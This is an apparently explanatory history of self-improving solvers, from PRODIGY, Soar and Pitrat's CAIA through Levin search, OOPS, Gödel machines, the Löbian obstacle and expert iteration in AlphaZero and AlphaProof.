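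PRODIGY came close to meeting Minsky's two requirements for a self-improving program. It had a description of its own problem-solving process, which it used in its proofs. Minton and Carbonell write in *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules* that people could extend both this description and the list of things worth explaining. To recognise improvements, PRODIGY estimated whether each rule saved more time than it took.

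When a solver relies on proofs, every rule it learns follows from what it already knew. The lecture slides *Explanation-Based Learning* state that the pure form of the method makes a solver faster but doesn't let it solve problems that it could not have solved before. The slides also cover the case where time is limited. A solver that must answer within a minute may get through a problem that used to take an hour, which is a new ability for its users. But being faster would not have let PRODIGY add an operator that its designers had forgotten.

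### When a correct rule slows the solver down

A control rule costs time whenever the solver checks its conditions, including all the times when they don't hold. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, concluded that a rule is worth keeping only if its total benefits exceed its total checking costs. Minton's formula for the average gain per check is:

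utility = (average time saved when the rule applies × share of checks in which it applies) − average cost of a check

A correct rule that saves a lot of time when it applies can still slow the solver down, because the solver has to check the rule at every decision. Suppose a rule takes 12 milliseconds to check, applies in 5 percent of decisions, and saves 200 milliseconds each time it applies. It saves an average of 200 × 0.05 = 10 milliseconds per decision, so the solver loses 2 milliseconds per decision by using it. If a simpler version of the rule took only 6 milliseconds to check, the solver would gain 4 milliseconds per decision.

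PRODIGY used both remedies. It simplified new rules so that they were faster to check, then monitored them in use and discarded those that took more time to check than they saved. *Learning Search Control Knowledge* (Zito-Wolf, 1991), a review of Minton's book of the same name, reports that PRODIGY kept only about 20 percent of the rules. Minton tested these on several hundred problems in block stacking, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. They made PRODIGY two to three times as fast, close to what hand-written rules achieved. Without either the simplification or the discarding, the results were much worse.

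Most of the useful rules came from failures and from goals that interfered with each other, and few came from successes. Zito-Wolf thought this might be partly an artefact, since PRODIGY was more selective about which successes it learned from. Etzioni (1990), in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, attributed PRODIGY's success to explanations that are not recursive, meaning they don't contain a smaller version of themselves. A proof that a tower of ten blocks can be built is recursive because it relies on a proof for nine, and a rule made from it may fit only towers of ten. Explanations of failure tend to be shorter and apply more widely.

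Etzioni also wrote STATIC, a program that derived control rules without solving any training problems. It analysed the description of a subject in advance, somewhat like an optimising compiler. STATIC matched PRODIGY's performance in all of Minton's subjects, so PRODIGY hadn't needed experience to make its gains there.

People had also helped PRODIGY to learn. Minton ordered the training problems from easy to hard because the system found better explanations for simple problems, and some of the simplifications relied on knowledge of the subject. The monitor that judged whether rules were worth keeping was not entirely reliable either. If a good rule and a poor one led to the same choice, they shared the credit for the time saved, and the monitor could discard the good one.

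### Expensive chunks

Soar had no such monitor. Tambe and colleagues measured how learning affected its performance on eight tasks, most of them small puzzles. The second column below gives the factor by which learning reduced the number of steps, where a step is one action by a rule. The third gives the factor by which learning increased the time per step, calculated from their figures.

| Task | Fewer steps | More time per step | Overall speedup |
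|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 11.6 | 1.1 | 10.3 |
| Water jugs | 9.1 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Farmer | 11.1 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Eight-puzzle | 6.5 | 6.7 | 0.99 |
| Grid | 13.5 | 17 | 0.85 |
| 2-Queens | 5.2 | 17 | 0.32 |
| Magic square | 6.6 | 25 | 0.25 |

Learning reduced the number of steps in all eight tasks, but in the last four Soar took at least as much time as before. On the magic square, it was four times slower after learning just five rules. The problem was rare, occurring in only these four of the several dozen tasks in the project's history, but nothing in Soar could predict or prevent it.

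The grid task shows how a single rule can require so much computation. Soar has to get from one point on a grid to another four steps away, and its representation lists the four neighbours of every point but not their directions. While solving the problem, Soar considers four neighbours per step and uses heuristics or outside guidance to choose among them. It learns a chunk that applies when a path of four connections leads from the current point to the destination, and that gives preference to the first step on that path.

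To check this condition, Soar's matching procedure follows every path from the current point. It produces 4 partial matches for the first connection, 16 for the second, 64 for the third and 256 for the fourth. The total is 340, compared with 4 in an ordinary step. The rule thus replaced a short search guided by heuristics with a longer one that Soar couldn't guide, because the matching procedure is fixed and always finds every match.

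Tambe and colleagues first tried to speed up the checks by putting each rule's conditions in a better order. Finding that order is a preliminary problem, like the parcel firm's search for the best sequence of heuristics, and can take just as long. A program that found the best order took up to an hour for a single rule. The new orders cut the time per step by a factor of two to three in the four bad tasks, but it was still well above its level before learning.

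They also considered having Soar weigh the time each rule saved against the time it took up, as PRODIGY did. Soar's design ruled this out because Soar could add rules but could not inspect, change or delete them, so it could not work out which ones were slowing it down. Fixed code could have done this, but Soar's designers did not want Soar to be bound by built-in judgments even when they were wrong. Asking a user to remove bad rules, as Lenat did with EURISKO, conflicted with the aim of building a system that could maintain itself.

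Instead, they restricted the representation so that an attribute could have only one value. A point's four "neighbours" became four separate attributes for the points above, below, left and right. A rule learned from a path that goes up, right, up and right then produces only 4 partial matches, one for each connection. Rules learned from restricted rules obey the same restriction, so learning can't bring back the kind that is slow to match.

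The restricted Soar's rules take less work to match but are less general. A path of p steps can end at (p + 1)² different points, and Soar needs a separate rule for each. For paths of four steps, this means 25 rules with 4 partial matches each, for a total of 100 partial matches instead of 340. For ten steps, it means 121 rules and 1,210 partial matches instead of about 1.4 million. The restricted Soar therefore uses more memory but searches much faster.

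On the magic square, learning cut the restricted version's time from 12.6 seconds to 2.7, whereas it had increased the old version's time from 13.9 seconds to 18.7. On the Eight-puzzle, the time fell from 26.7 seconds to 8.9, but Soar needed 86 rules where 11 had been enough, and the researchers selected additional practice problems by hand to cover the gaps. The later paper *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* raises the same objection to the method, that it can take many more rules to represent the same task. Without a limit on the number of rules, the total computation can grow large even if each rule requires little.

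A better-suited representation made the same learning mechanism useful instead of harmful, as it had when Lenat split EURISKO's rules into slots. In both cases a person found the new representation, which the solver's own learning could not have produced.

### Pitrat's artificial researcher

Jacques Pitrat, a pioneer of AI in France, thought that people would probably never get far enough in AI without help. He gives his reasons in the *Note on the Terminology* and first chapter of his book *Artificial Beings* (Pitrat, 2009). He argues that a person can hold only about seven items in mind at once, because evolution shaped the brain for hunting and raising children, not for managing large programs, so AI might be too difficult for us. He therefore wanted AI to help build AI, and from 1985 he worked on a program called CAIA, short for the French for "an artificial AI researcher".

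He compared this with computer design. Engineers built the first computers without help from computers, but nobody could design a modern processor that way. The comparison is good evidence that people need better tools as their work gets harder. It is weaker evidence that the tool has to be an AI researcher, since most programs that help design chips are narrow and don't improve themselves.

Each version of CAIA helped Pitrat make the next, and by 2009 he had reached about version 1,500. He expected each version either to allow a bigger step or to need less human help. The number of versions alone doesn't show whether this happened, because a new version could add a major method or just a single correction.

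CAIA grew out of Pitrat's interest in metaknowledge, or knowledge about knowledge, such as advice on which rule to try first. He had put this into practice in 1983 in a system called MACISTE, according to *Introduction (FR)* (Baron and Grandbastien, 2022), written for a journal issue in his memory. Most programs of the time embedded such advice in their code, but MACISTE stored it as explicit statements, which a program can examine and change. In this, Pitrat made the opposite choice to the designers of Soar.

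### How CAIA worked

CAIA's main task was to solve constraint problems, which require finding values that satisfy a list of conditions. Sudoku is an example. CAIA's solver, MALICE, took its approach from ALICE, a program that Pitrat's colleague Jean-Louis Laurière wrote in the 1970s. MALICE looked for elegant solutions, which rely on deduction and require trying few cases.

The puzzle SEND + MORE = MONEY, in which each letter stands for a different digit, illustrates the difference. There are 720 ways to assign digits to M, O and S, but reasoning can settle all three letters without trying any of them. The sum of two four-digit numbers is below 20,000, so M is 1. MORE is then below 2,000 and the sum below 12,000, so O is 0 or 1, and it must be 0 because M is already 1. That puts MORE below 1,100 and MONEY at 10,200 or above, so SEND is above 9,100 and S is 9.

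Pitrat (2008), in *A Step toward an Artificial Artificial Intelligence Scientist*, lists five modules, or agents, and names MALICE and two others as the most important. MONITOR watched MALICE at work. MANAGER did most of what one would expect of a researcher:

- It chose what to do next, created new problems and ran experiments.
- It generated the knowledge that MALICE used, and wrote specialised search programs for particular problems.
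- It looked for symmetries in the statement of a problem. A magic square, for instance, is still one when mirrored, so a solver that knows this can skip half the search.
- It looked for anomalies in the results, gathered the information needed to find bugs, and tried to explain why MALICE had missed an elegant solution.

Like AM, CAIA rated its waiting tasks and started with those that were both important and easy. It could also examine its own failures, which AM couldn't, and so find improvement tasks without relying on a person to notice them.

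### A month without Pitrat, and the work that came after

Pitrat let CAIA run continuously for more than a month at a time on an ordinary PC with 512 megabytes of memory. He called these runs "lives" and didn't monitor them. CAIA invented methods, tried them on problems, made up more problems, and compared alternative methods by experiment. Bugs occurred, but none stopped it. If a bug sent it into an endless loop, it detected the loop and broke out.

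That is a considerable achievement in robustness, especially compared with EURISKO. But CAIA could not complete an improvement to itself on its own. It analysed its experiments and found the faulty instructions. Pitrat interpreted the analyses, corrected the instructions, and decided when to make a new version and what to change in it.

Pitrat usually stopped a life after a month because by then he had more than enough ideas for improvements. A longer life would apparently have taught him less than a new one with the improvements in place. So how fast CAIA improved depended on how quickly he could study a month of results and revise the program, and a faster computer would not have helped him much. He wrote that he hoped artificial researchers would one day need no human help, but that CAIA was very far from that.

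Pitrat kept working on CAIA until shortly before he died in October 2019, aged 85. At a memorial seminar the following March, Starynkevitch presented the code, which he had put online (*From CAIA to RefPerSys*, 2020). CAIA had generated all 506,160 lines of its own C code. By a standard formula, a program of this size would take people about 138 years of work, but the formula is meant for programs written by people. Generated code is often much longer than the statements it comes from, so the number of lines doesn't measure how much CAIA contributed.

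The program still ran. It took about 15 minutes to compile, and Starynkevitch found some flaws, including a faulty file that CAIA had generated and a rigid way of using memory that he considered a design mistake.

Pitrat had acknowledged that CAIA used two programs it had not written, the Linux operating system and the compiler GCC. He told Starynkevitch that CAIA hardly depended on GCC, since it used only a small part of the C language. Starynkevitch checked and found that compiling CAIA used about 80 percent of GCC's optimisation steps. He estimated that turning them off would make CAIA perhaps 30 percent slower. Part of CAIA's speed therefore came from GCC, a large, fixed program that other people maintained.

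Nobody took over Pitrat's role in developing CAIA. According to Baron and Grandbastien, he thought a system like it required a researcher to spend at least half their time on it for many years, which hardly fits a modern scientific career. He also saw no good way to publish or evaluate software that improves itself over such a long period. By March 2020, Starynkevitch and two contributors in India had started a successor, RefPerSys, which was also meant to use each version to generate the next. It still lacked a task scheduler, and Starynkevitch was looking for volunteers, funding and a real problem for it to solve.

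## Self-improvement by exhaustive search and by proof, since 1973

Soar could add rules but not change the way it learned, and CAIA needed Pitrat to correct its instructions. Researchers taking a more mathematical approach have studied what a solver could achieve if it tried every possible program, or if it could rewrite any part of itself after proving that the change was worthwhile. They have proved theorems about how well such solvers perform, but most of the theorems ignore constant factors, which can be astronomically large.

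### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin, a Soviet mathematician, described a search that works for any problem whose solutions a program can check. Factoring a large number is such a problem, because a program can check the factors by multiplying them. The search tries all programs in some language. Some never stop, so it can't run them one after another. Instead, it gives each program a share of the computing time, which halves with every extra bit of the program's length.

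Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes the search in rounds. In a round with time limit T, a program of l bits gets at most T/2ˡ steps, including those used to check its output. If no program solves the problem, T doubles and the next round begins.

Suppose a 20-bit program solves the problem in one millisecond. The search runs it for a full millisecond once T reaches 2²⁰ milliseconds, or about 17 minutes. The repeated rounds can multiply this by up to four. A 60-bit program that runs just as fast would take about 37 million years to find.

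The factor of 2²⁰ stays the same however large the problem is, since the same short program might factorise numbers of ten digits or a thousand. Computer scientists often compare methods only by how their running time grows with problem size, and by that standard Levin search is as good as the best program it could find. Schmidhuber's former postdoc Marcus Hutter later reduced the factor to barely more than 1 by also searching for proofs that programs are correct and fast. But his method adds a fixed amount of work, which may also be enormous, and Schmidhuber, who admired both methods, wrote that constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense in this universe.

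A solver could search faster by reusing its earlier solutions. If this lets it write the 20-bit program in 8 bits, for example by calling an old solution as a single instruction, the factor falls from 2²⁰ to 2⁸. The search becomes 4,096 times faster and takes about a quarter of a second.

However, a shorter code for some programs means a longer code for others. Schmidhuber and his colleagues had tried raising the probability of every program that had solved a problem, using a fixed learning rate. This could slow the search if the next problem needed something different.

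### OOPS and the Towers of Hanoi

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), from 2002, limits that risk. It solves a series of tasks in order and "freezes" each successful program, so that later programs can run it or edit copies of it but can't change the original. For the next task, OOPS spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and half on fresh programs, which have to solve all the tasks so far. Even if the old solutions are useless, OOPS takes at most about eight times a successful program's running time divided by its probability.

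OOPS runs a program while still composing it, and the instructions already chosen can redirect the search for the rest of the program by changing the probabilities of later instructions.

Schmidhuber tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. But a short recursive program can produce all the moves. It moves the upper n − 1 disks out of the way, moves the largest disk, and puts the others back on top of it.

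OOPS started with 71 instructions. In a week on a personal computer running one to two million steps per second, it could not solve the Towers of Hanoi for more than three disks. Schmidhuber therefore gave it an easier series first, in which it had to write k ones followed by k twos, for k from 1 to 30. Like the Towers of Hanoi, this task has a recursive solution. He added two instructions for the easier series, one that writes a 1 and one that writes a 2.

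| Solved so far | Steps (billions) |
|---|---|
| Ones and twos, k = 1 | 0.0005 |
| k up to 3 | 0.1 |
| k up to 4 | 2.85 |
| k up to 6, by a program that works for every k | 30.67 |
| k up to 30 | 30.67 |
| Hanoi with up to 2 disks | 260 |
| Up to 3 disks, by a program that works for any number | 541 |
| Up to 30 disks | 679 |

The whole run took about four days. For k up to 5, OOPS kept extending its old program, which became long and clumsy. At k = 6, it was quicker to find a new, much shorter program that solved all the cases. OOPS then used this program to finish the other 24 tasks in about 20 milliseconds.

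The Hanoi program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probabilities of the instructions in the frozen program for ones and twos, including those that define a procedure and make it call itself. This makes the other seven instructions together nearly 700,000 times as probable. Including the first three lowers the program's probability by a factor of about 330, so the net effect is to make it roughly 2,000 times as probable. Schmidhuber rounds this to "1000 or so". He estimates that the search would have taken several years without this increase.

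This is a measured case of one solution speeding up the search for another, which the records of EURISKO don't provide. But the speedup happened once, and Schmidhuber had chosen the easier series to produce it. He had also supplied an instruction for moving a disk and two for exchanging the roles of the pegs, and had raised some probabilities by hand. He calculated that OOPS could have found the solution without any training if the language had contained only the seven instructions the solution needs. The program would have been about 13,000 times as probable in that language as it was after everything OOPS had learned.

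OOPS doesn't make up easier tasks for itself, and solving a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer than solving the final task alone. Finding the useful parts of frozen programs also gets harder as the programs accumulate. Faster computers help only a little with large gaps between tasks. Schmidhuber estimated that an OOPS with the mass of the sun, running at the physical limits of computation, might find an additional 200-bit program within a minute. An additional 300-bit program would remain out of reach for centuries, because the extra 100 bits multiply the search time by about 10³⁰.

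### The Gödel machine

OOPS has a fixed core, since its programs cannot change how it divides its time or which solutions it freezes. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design that would let a solver rewrite all its software. The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can refer to itself.

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One works on the main task and can be any existing method. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a rewrite of the software together with a proof that the rewrite is useful. The proofs start from axioms, which the designer has to supply:

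- how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the rewards the machine can receive and the costs of its actions
- what it may assume about its environment, possibly only in terms of probabilities
- the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability theory
- the machine's initial software, including the proof searcher
- the utility function, which defines what counts as success

A typical utility function is the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life. This sum automatically accounts for the time spent searching for proofs, which the machine could have used for other work.

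The proof searcher uses a form of Levin search to try programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to two earlier lines. One instruction reads part of the memory and records its contents as a theorem, because running a computation is sometimes the fastest way to learn its result. If the axioms are true, no instruction can add a false step to a proof.

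The machine makes a rewrite only after proving that switching to it at a certain time has higher expected utility than not switching. The expected utility of not switching accounts for any better rewrites the searcher might find if it kept searching.

For example, suppose a machine has 100 hours left, solves one problem an hour and gets one point for each. Rewrite A would double its speed but delete the proof searcher. If the machine continues without installing A, after 10 hours it will find rewrite B, which triples the original speed. Installing either rewrite takes an hour, during which the machine solves nothing.

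- With A, it scores 99 × 2 = 198 points.
- If it waits for B, it scores 10 + 89 × 3 = 277 points. The machine therefore can't prove that A is better, and doesn't install it.
- If A kept the proof searcher and didn't delay it, the machine could install A now and B later. It would score 9 × 2 + 89 × 3 = 285 points, and A would be worth installing.

The machine doesn't have to calculate such totals exactly. To justify doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher, it may be enough to prove that the time saved over a long life exceeds the short time needed to make the change.

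### What the optimality theorem promises

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", meaning that if the axioms are consistent, starting the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. The proof is short because the machine must prove almost exactly this before switching. The test also accounts for later rewrites, since a rewrite that would lead to bad ones later would have lower expected utility and so would fail.

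The result covers only the rewrites the machine makes. It doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever make one or perform well at its main task. "Optimal" is also relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial proof searcher. If an axiom about the environment is false, the machine may correctly derive that a harmful rewrite is useful.

Above all, the theorem doesn't guarantee speed. Schmidhuber puts the typical constant slowdown of Levin search at far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A Gödel machine could in principle prove that it should switch to a faster proof searcher, but it has to use the slow one to find the first such proof. If the shortest program that writes this proof has 1,000 bits, the search takes about 10³⁰¹ times as long as running that program. A designer could avoid the wait by supplying a good proof searcher at the start, but would then be making the first and perhaps hardest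 improvement by hand.

An optimal rewrite does not necessarily make a Gödel machine more intelligent. In an environment that rewards pressing one lever as fast as possible, the machine might delete its proof searcher to save time. It could even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement scored higher under the old one.

### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber examined how to build the Gödel machine in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011). In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink said that building it was still "ongoing work". MIRI was collaborating on the project.

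By then Steunebrink had written Sleight, a programming system that lets running code inspect and change itself. A Sleight program can access its source code, variables and call stack, the record of which procedures are waiting for others to finish. Sleight divides a computation into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two, which gives a program about 50 million opportunities per second to examine itself. A program can easily cripple itself by changing itself, but it can't crash the virtual machine that runs it.

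Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved. He was still working on a description of Sleight's own rules that a program running on Sleight could reason about. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would work, because they are usually designed to reason about things that don't change. Here, the thing they reasoned about would include the theorem prover itself, while it was running and had limited time.

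He thought people might have to raise systems such as the Gödel machine somewhat like children, with tests and corrections, and did not expect anyone to switch one on and just wait. He was also working on a different architecture, AERA, that was meant to grow with such guidance.

Schmidhuber's group had used a method without proofs in the 1990s. Under the group's success-story algorithm, a learner changed itself, including how it made changes, and later undid any changes not followed by a lasting rise in its rate of reward. Two recent coding agents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, also replace proof with testing. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* therefore calls the Huxley-Gödel Machine a step toward a true Gödel machine.

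### Good rewrites without a proof

By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list has true statements in its language that it can't prove. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore some good rewrites, even with unlimited time. Schmidhuber notes that for some environments and utility functions, the machine could never prove any rewrite useful.

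The theorem doesn't rule out self-improvement in general, since many good rewrites may have short proofs, and it doesn't limit how good the machine can become. A real machine is probably limited more by having too little time and memory to find many of the proofs that do exist.

A program might test whether each even number it uses is the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, deleting the test would save time and do no harm. A programmer who had seen the test succeed a billion times would probably delete it. A Gödel machine could delete it only after proving the conjecture, at least for the numbers it will use, and nobody has proved the conjecture in general.

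Schmidhuber argues that these limits shouldn't worry us, because humans can't do much either when there is no proof that a change is useful. That seems wrong about engineering, where programmers adopt most changes because they pass tests, and accept that some will turn out badly.

### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem, from 1955, creates a different problem. Suppose machine A acts only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. Before building a faster machine B that follows the same rule with the same axioms, A would have to prove that building B is safe.

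1. B will take actions that A can't work out in advance, or there would be little point in building it. A therefore needs a general proof that whatever B does will be safe.
2. B takes an action x only if it has proved from T that x is safe.
3. So A has to prove from T that, for every action x, *if* T proves that x is safe, *then* x is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about a particular x only if T also proves outright that x is safe.
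5. If A could prove it for every x, T would therefore prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones, and its proofs would be worthless.

Step 4 is the surprising one. Write □φ for "T proves φ". By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The proof uses a self-referring sentence ψ, equivalent to □ψ → φ, or "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

- If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, since it can verify its own proofs. From ψ and □ψ it gets φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
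- By assumption, T also proves □φ → φ. Together these give □ψ → φ.
- But that is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. It then proves □ψ as well, and therefore φ.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for self-modifying machines and called it the Löbian obstacle. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses "tiling" for an agent that creates successors like itself. An agent can't trust its successor in general, even if the successor is an exact copy and everything it will ever prove is true. A participant in the online discussion *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification* pointed out that the obstacle isn't simply another case of good changes that lack proofs.

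Despite this obstacle, A can still approve any rewrite whose effects it can prove directly. For example, it might prove that a new proof checker accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one in half the time. Such proofs may be enough for a Gödel machine, which has to prove only that one future is better than another. Steunebrink listed Löb's theorem among the possible hurdles for his implementation but did not claim that it was fatal.

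One way around the obstacle is to give A an additional axiom that whatever T proves about safety is true. A can then trust a successor that uses T, but the successor lacks the additional axiom and can't trust a copy of itself. To allow for ten generations, the first machine would need a stack of ten such axioms. Each generation would have one fewer than the last, so the machines would reason from weaker axioms at each step, even though each step is supposed to be an improvement.

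Another approach is to keep part of the system fixed. One suggestion in the comments on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* is for A to prove only that B will follow the same rule and build only successors that do the same. This replaces a proof that B's actions will be safe with a proof about how B chooses them. It works, but no machine in the series could then improve its logic. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about later tiling-agents research, similarly favours assuming that the learning algorithm has a fixed upper level, with the rest of the system still able to become very powerful under it.

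Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), proposes that agents reason about which statements they are entitled to assert instead of which are provable. This handles the case where one agent has to endorse a particular judgement by another. Self-modification is harder because the first agent has to endorse all future judgements at once. Weaver's solution is to let the second agent think but not act, which in a self-modifying machine could mean that some parts of the code may not be changed.

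Others change the logic itself. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences. The paper proposes two replacements meant to avoid this and still give a reasonable account of what a rational agent knows and believes.

A more radical option is to stop requiring proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses programs that estimate mathematical quantities from incomplete arguments and revise the estimates when given better ones. Such a program would trust itself if it changed its estimate after seeing an argument that a convincing argument exists, even without seeing the convincing argument itself. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, though the paper claims only that this kind of self-trust is plausible.

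How much the Löbian obstacle matters depends on whether advanced solvers will rely on proof. Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), points out that AI's recent success came from a shift from logic towards statistical learning. A system that adopts whichever successor scores best on a test avoids the obstacle, but it has no proof that the successor will behave well in cases the test left out.

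### How much information a program can add to itself

The third limit concerns algorithmic information. For a program p, this is written K(p) and is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces p. It is very small for a text of a million identical letters and large for a million random digits.

Suppose a solver p₀ rewrites itself again and again without any input or random numbers. To reproduce its nth version, one needs only p₀, the number n, and a short program that runs p₀ until the nth rewrite. Therefore

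K(pₙ) ≤ K(p₀) + K(n) + c

where c is the length of that short program. The number n takes up little space. Even for a million rewrites, it needs about 20 bits, plus a few to mark where it ends. So an isolated solver can't raise its algorithmic information by much, however long it runs.

This rules out some improvements entirely. For example, the parcel firm's planner cannot learn facts about a city's December traffic by rewriting itself unless those facts follow from what it already contains.

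But the limit doesn't apply to speed. A short program can contain the rules of chess and a method for finding the best move by examining every possible continuation. It would play perfectly, but no computer could finish the search. A complete table of best moves would answer immediately, if anyone could store it. The table contains hardly more algorithmic information than the short program, because the program could generate it, so replacing the program with the table would stay within the limit. The LISP compiler that compiled itself also became much faster without any new information.

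Most solvers aren't isolated either. A solver can gain up to about m bits of information by reading m bits of data from measurements, users, experiments or other programs. If an evaluator outside the solver reports only whether a candidate passed or failed, each verdict adds at most one bit. An evaluator that is part of the solver's code and takes in nothing from outside adds none, though it can still help the solver find a faster version of itself. Random numbers also add information, but someone or something still has to pick out the useful results.

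OOPS turned a slow search into a fast program. Schmidhuber attributes its potential speed-up to outside information in the order of the tasks. In the Hanoi experiment, that information was his own judgement that a solver should learn to write ones and twos first.

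## Models that improve their own training, 2017 to 2026

The more OOPS and Soar learned, the more frozen programs or rules they had to search through. A neural network stores what it learns in a fixed number of adjustable values, called parameters, so running it takes the same time however much it has learned. Training changes the parameters in small steps to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. Since 2017, researchers have built solvers in which a trained network helps train its successor, either by producing solutions to learn from or by improving the system that does the training.

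### Expert iteration

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) described a method they called expert iteration, which alternates between a slow search, the "expert", and a fast network, the "apprentice". They tested it on Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite edges of the board.

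1. The apprentice plays against itself, which supplies positions.
2. In each position, the expert looks for the best move by playing out thousands of simulated games and spending more of them on moves that have done well so far.
3. A new apprentice trains on the expert's results, until it picks similar moves without looking ahead.
4. The expert uses the new apprentice to decide which moves deserve attention. Its search gets stronger, and the cycle starts again.

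In the first round, the apprentice, a neural network, learned from 400,000 moves made by a plain search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. It became about as strong as the search it imitated, winning 87 of 162 games against it. The search then used the network as a guide and won 97 percent of its games against the plain version. By comparison, doubling the plain search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56 percent against the original. If every further doubling had helped as much, the plain search would have needed about 14 doublings, or about 16,000 times as many simulations, to match the guided search. The network slowed the search by a factor of two.

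Soar's chunks also stored the result of a search so that the solver could use it immediately. Unlike a chunk, which repeats a result exactly, a network makes predictions for positions that were not in its training data. Some of these predictions are wrong, but the next search can correct them.

Anthony and colleagues point out that the gain from each round is limited by how much better the guided search plays than the network alone. The new apprentice learns by imitating the expert, which is the guided search, so it will normally get no better than that expert. If the search plays no better than the network, the apprentice has nothing left to learn from it.

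### AlphaZero

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a loop of this kind for chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave their program AlphaZero the rules of each game and a network with random parameters. For any position, the network returns a probability pₐ for each move a and an expected result v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The search returns πₐ, the share of its effort that went to each move. When the game is over, its result z is known, and training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

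(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how badly the network predicted the result. The second gets smaller as the network's probabilities approach the search's. If the search gives two moves probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, this term is 0.69 when the network gives each move 50 percent and falls to 0.33 when the network matches the search. The last term keeps the parameters from growing too large.

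AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's machine-learning chips (TPUs) to play games using search, and 64 newer ones to train the network. After four hours of training, or 300,000 steps, it played better than Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs.

The fully trained AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Like EURISKO when it designed chips, AlphaZero examined fewer candidates but chose them better.

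AlphaZero's network plays the game and also guides the search that produces its training data. AlphaZero therefore meets the condition for recursive self-improvement, unlike the parcel firm's planner. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, so gains in one did not carry over to another. The training loop also could not change the search, the network architecture or the training procedure, all of which people had designed.

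The gains also appear to have shrunk as training continued. The first 300,000 steps took AlphaZero from random moves to Stockfish's level. After another 400,000 steps, it played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. That result corresponds to a lead of only about 100 points on the Elo rating scale, or an expected score of about 64 percent. The real slowdown may be smaller, because good chess players draw so often that further improvement hardly affects the score.

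The rules determine who has won, so evaluation requires no judgement. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, also tested each new network and adopted it only if it won at least 55 percent of its games against the best earlier one. AlphaZero dropped this test and continued from the latest network.

### Proofs instead of games

Mathematics has an equally strict evaluator in the proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. But mathematics has no opponent and no starting position from which all problems arise, so someone has to supply the problems.

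*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2023) applied expert iteration, which alternates between search and learning, to a language model that wrote proofs. With the same amount of computing, this worked far better than search alone. When the problems varied enough in difficulty, the model solved easy ones, trained on the proofs, and went on to harder ones.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is a much larger system of this type. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how it writes proofs in Lean, a language with its own proof checker. A proof in Lean consists of "tactics", commands that each change what remains to be proved. To show that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one tactic can take "P and Q" as an assumption and another can use it to simplify the goal. AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter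 network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps are left. A search similar to AlphaZero's then tries the suggested tactics. If a tactic splits the goal into parts, the proof must cover every part, so the search concentrates on the one that looks hardest.

The network first learned from code, mathematical text and 300,000 steps of human proofs. The main loop required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a version of Google's language model Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of these were alternative translations of the same problem.

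Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn from them because it tried to disprove statements as well as prove them. For example, if a translator rendered Goldbach's conjecture as "every even number is the sum of two primes", without excluding 2, the statement would be false, and AlphaProof could learn from disproving it.

A program called the matchmaker assigned problems to AlphaProof. It favoured new problems and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time. It gave low priority to problems that AlphaProof had mastered or kept failing, and allowed more search after a failure. AlphaProof trained only on successful proofs and disproofs.

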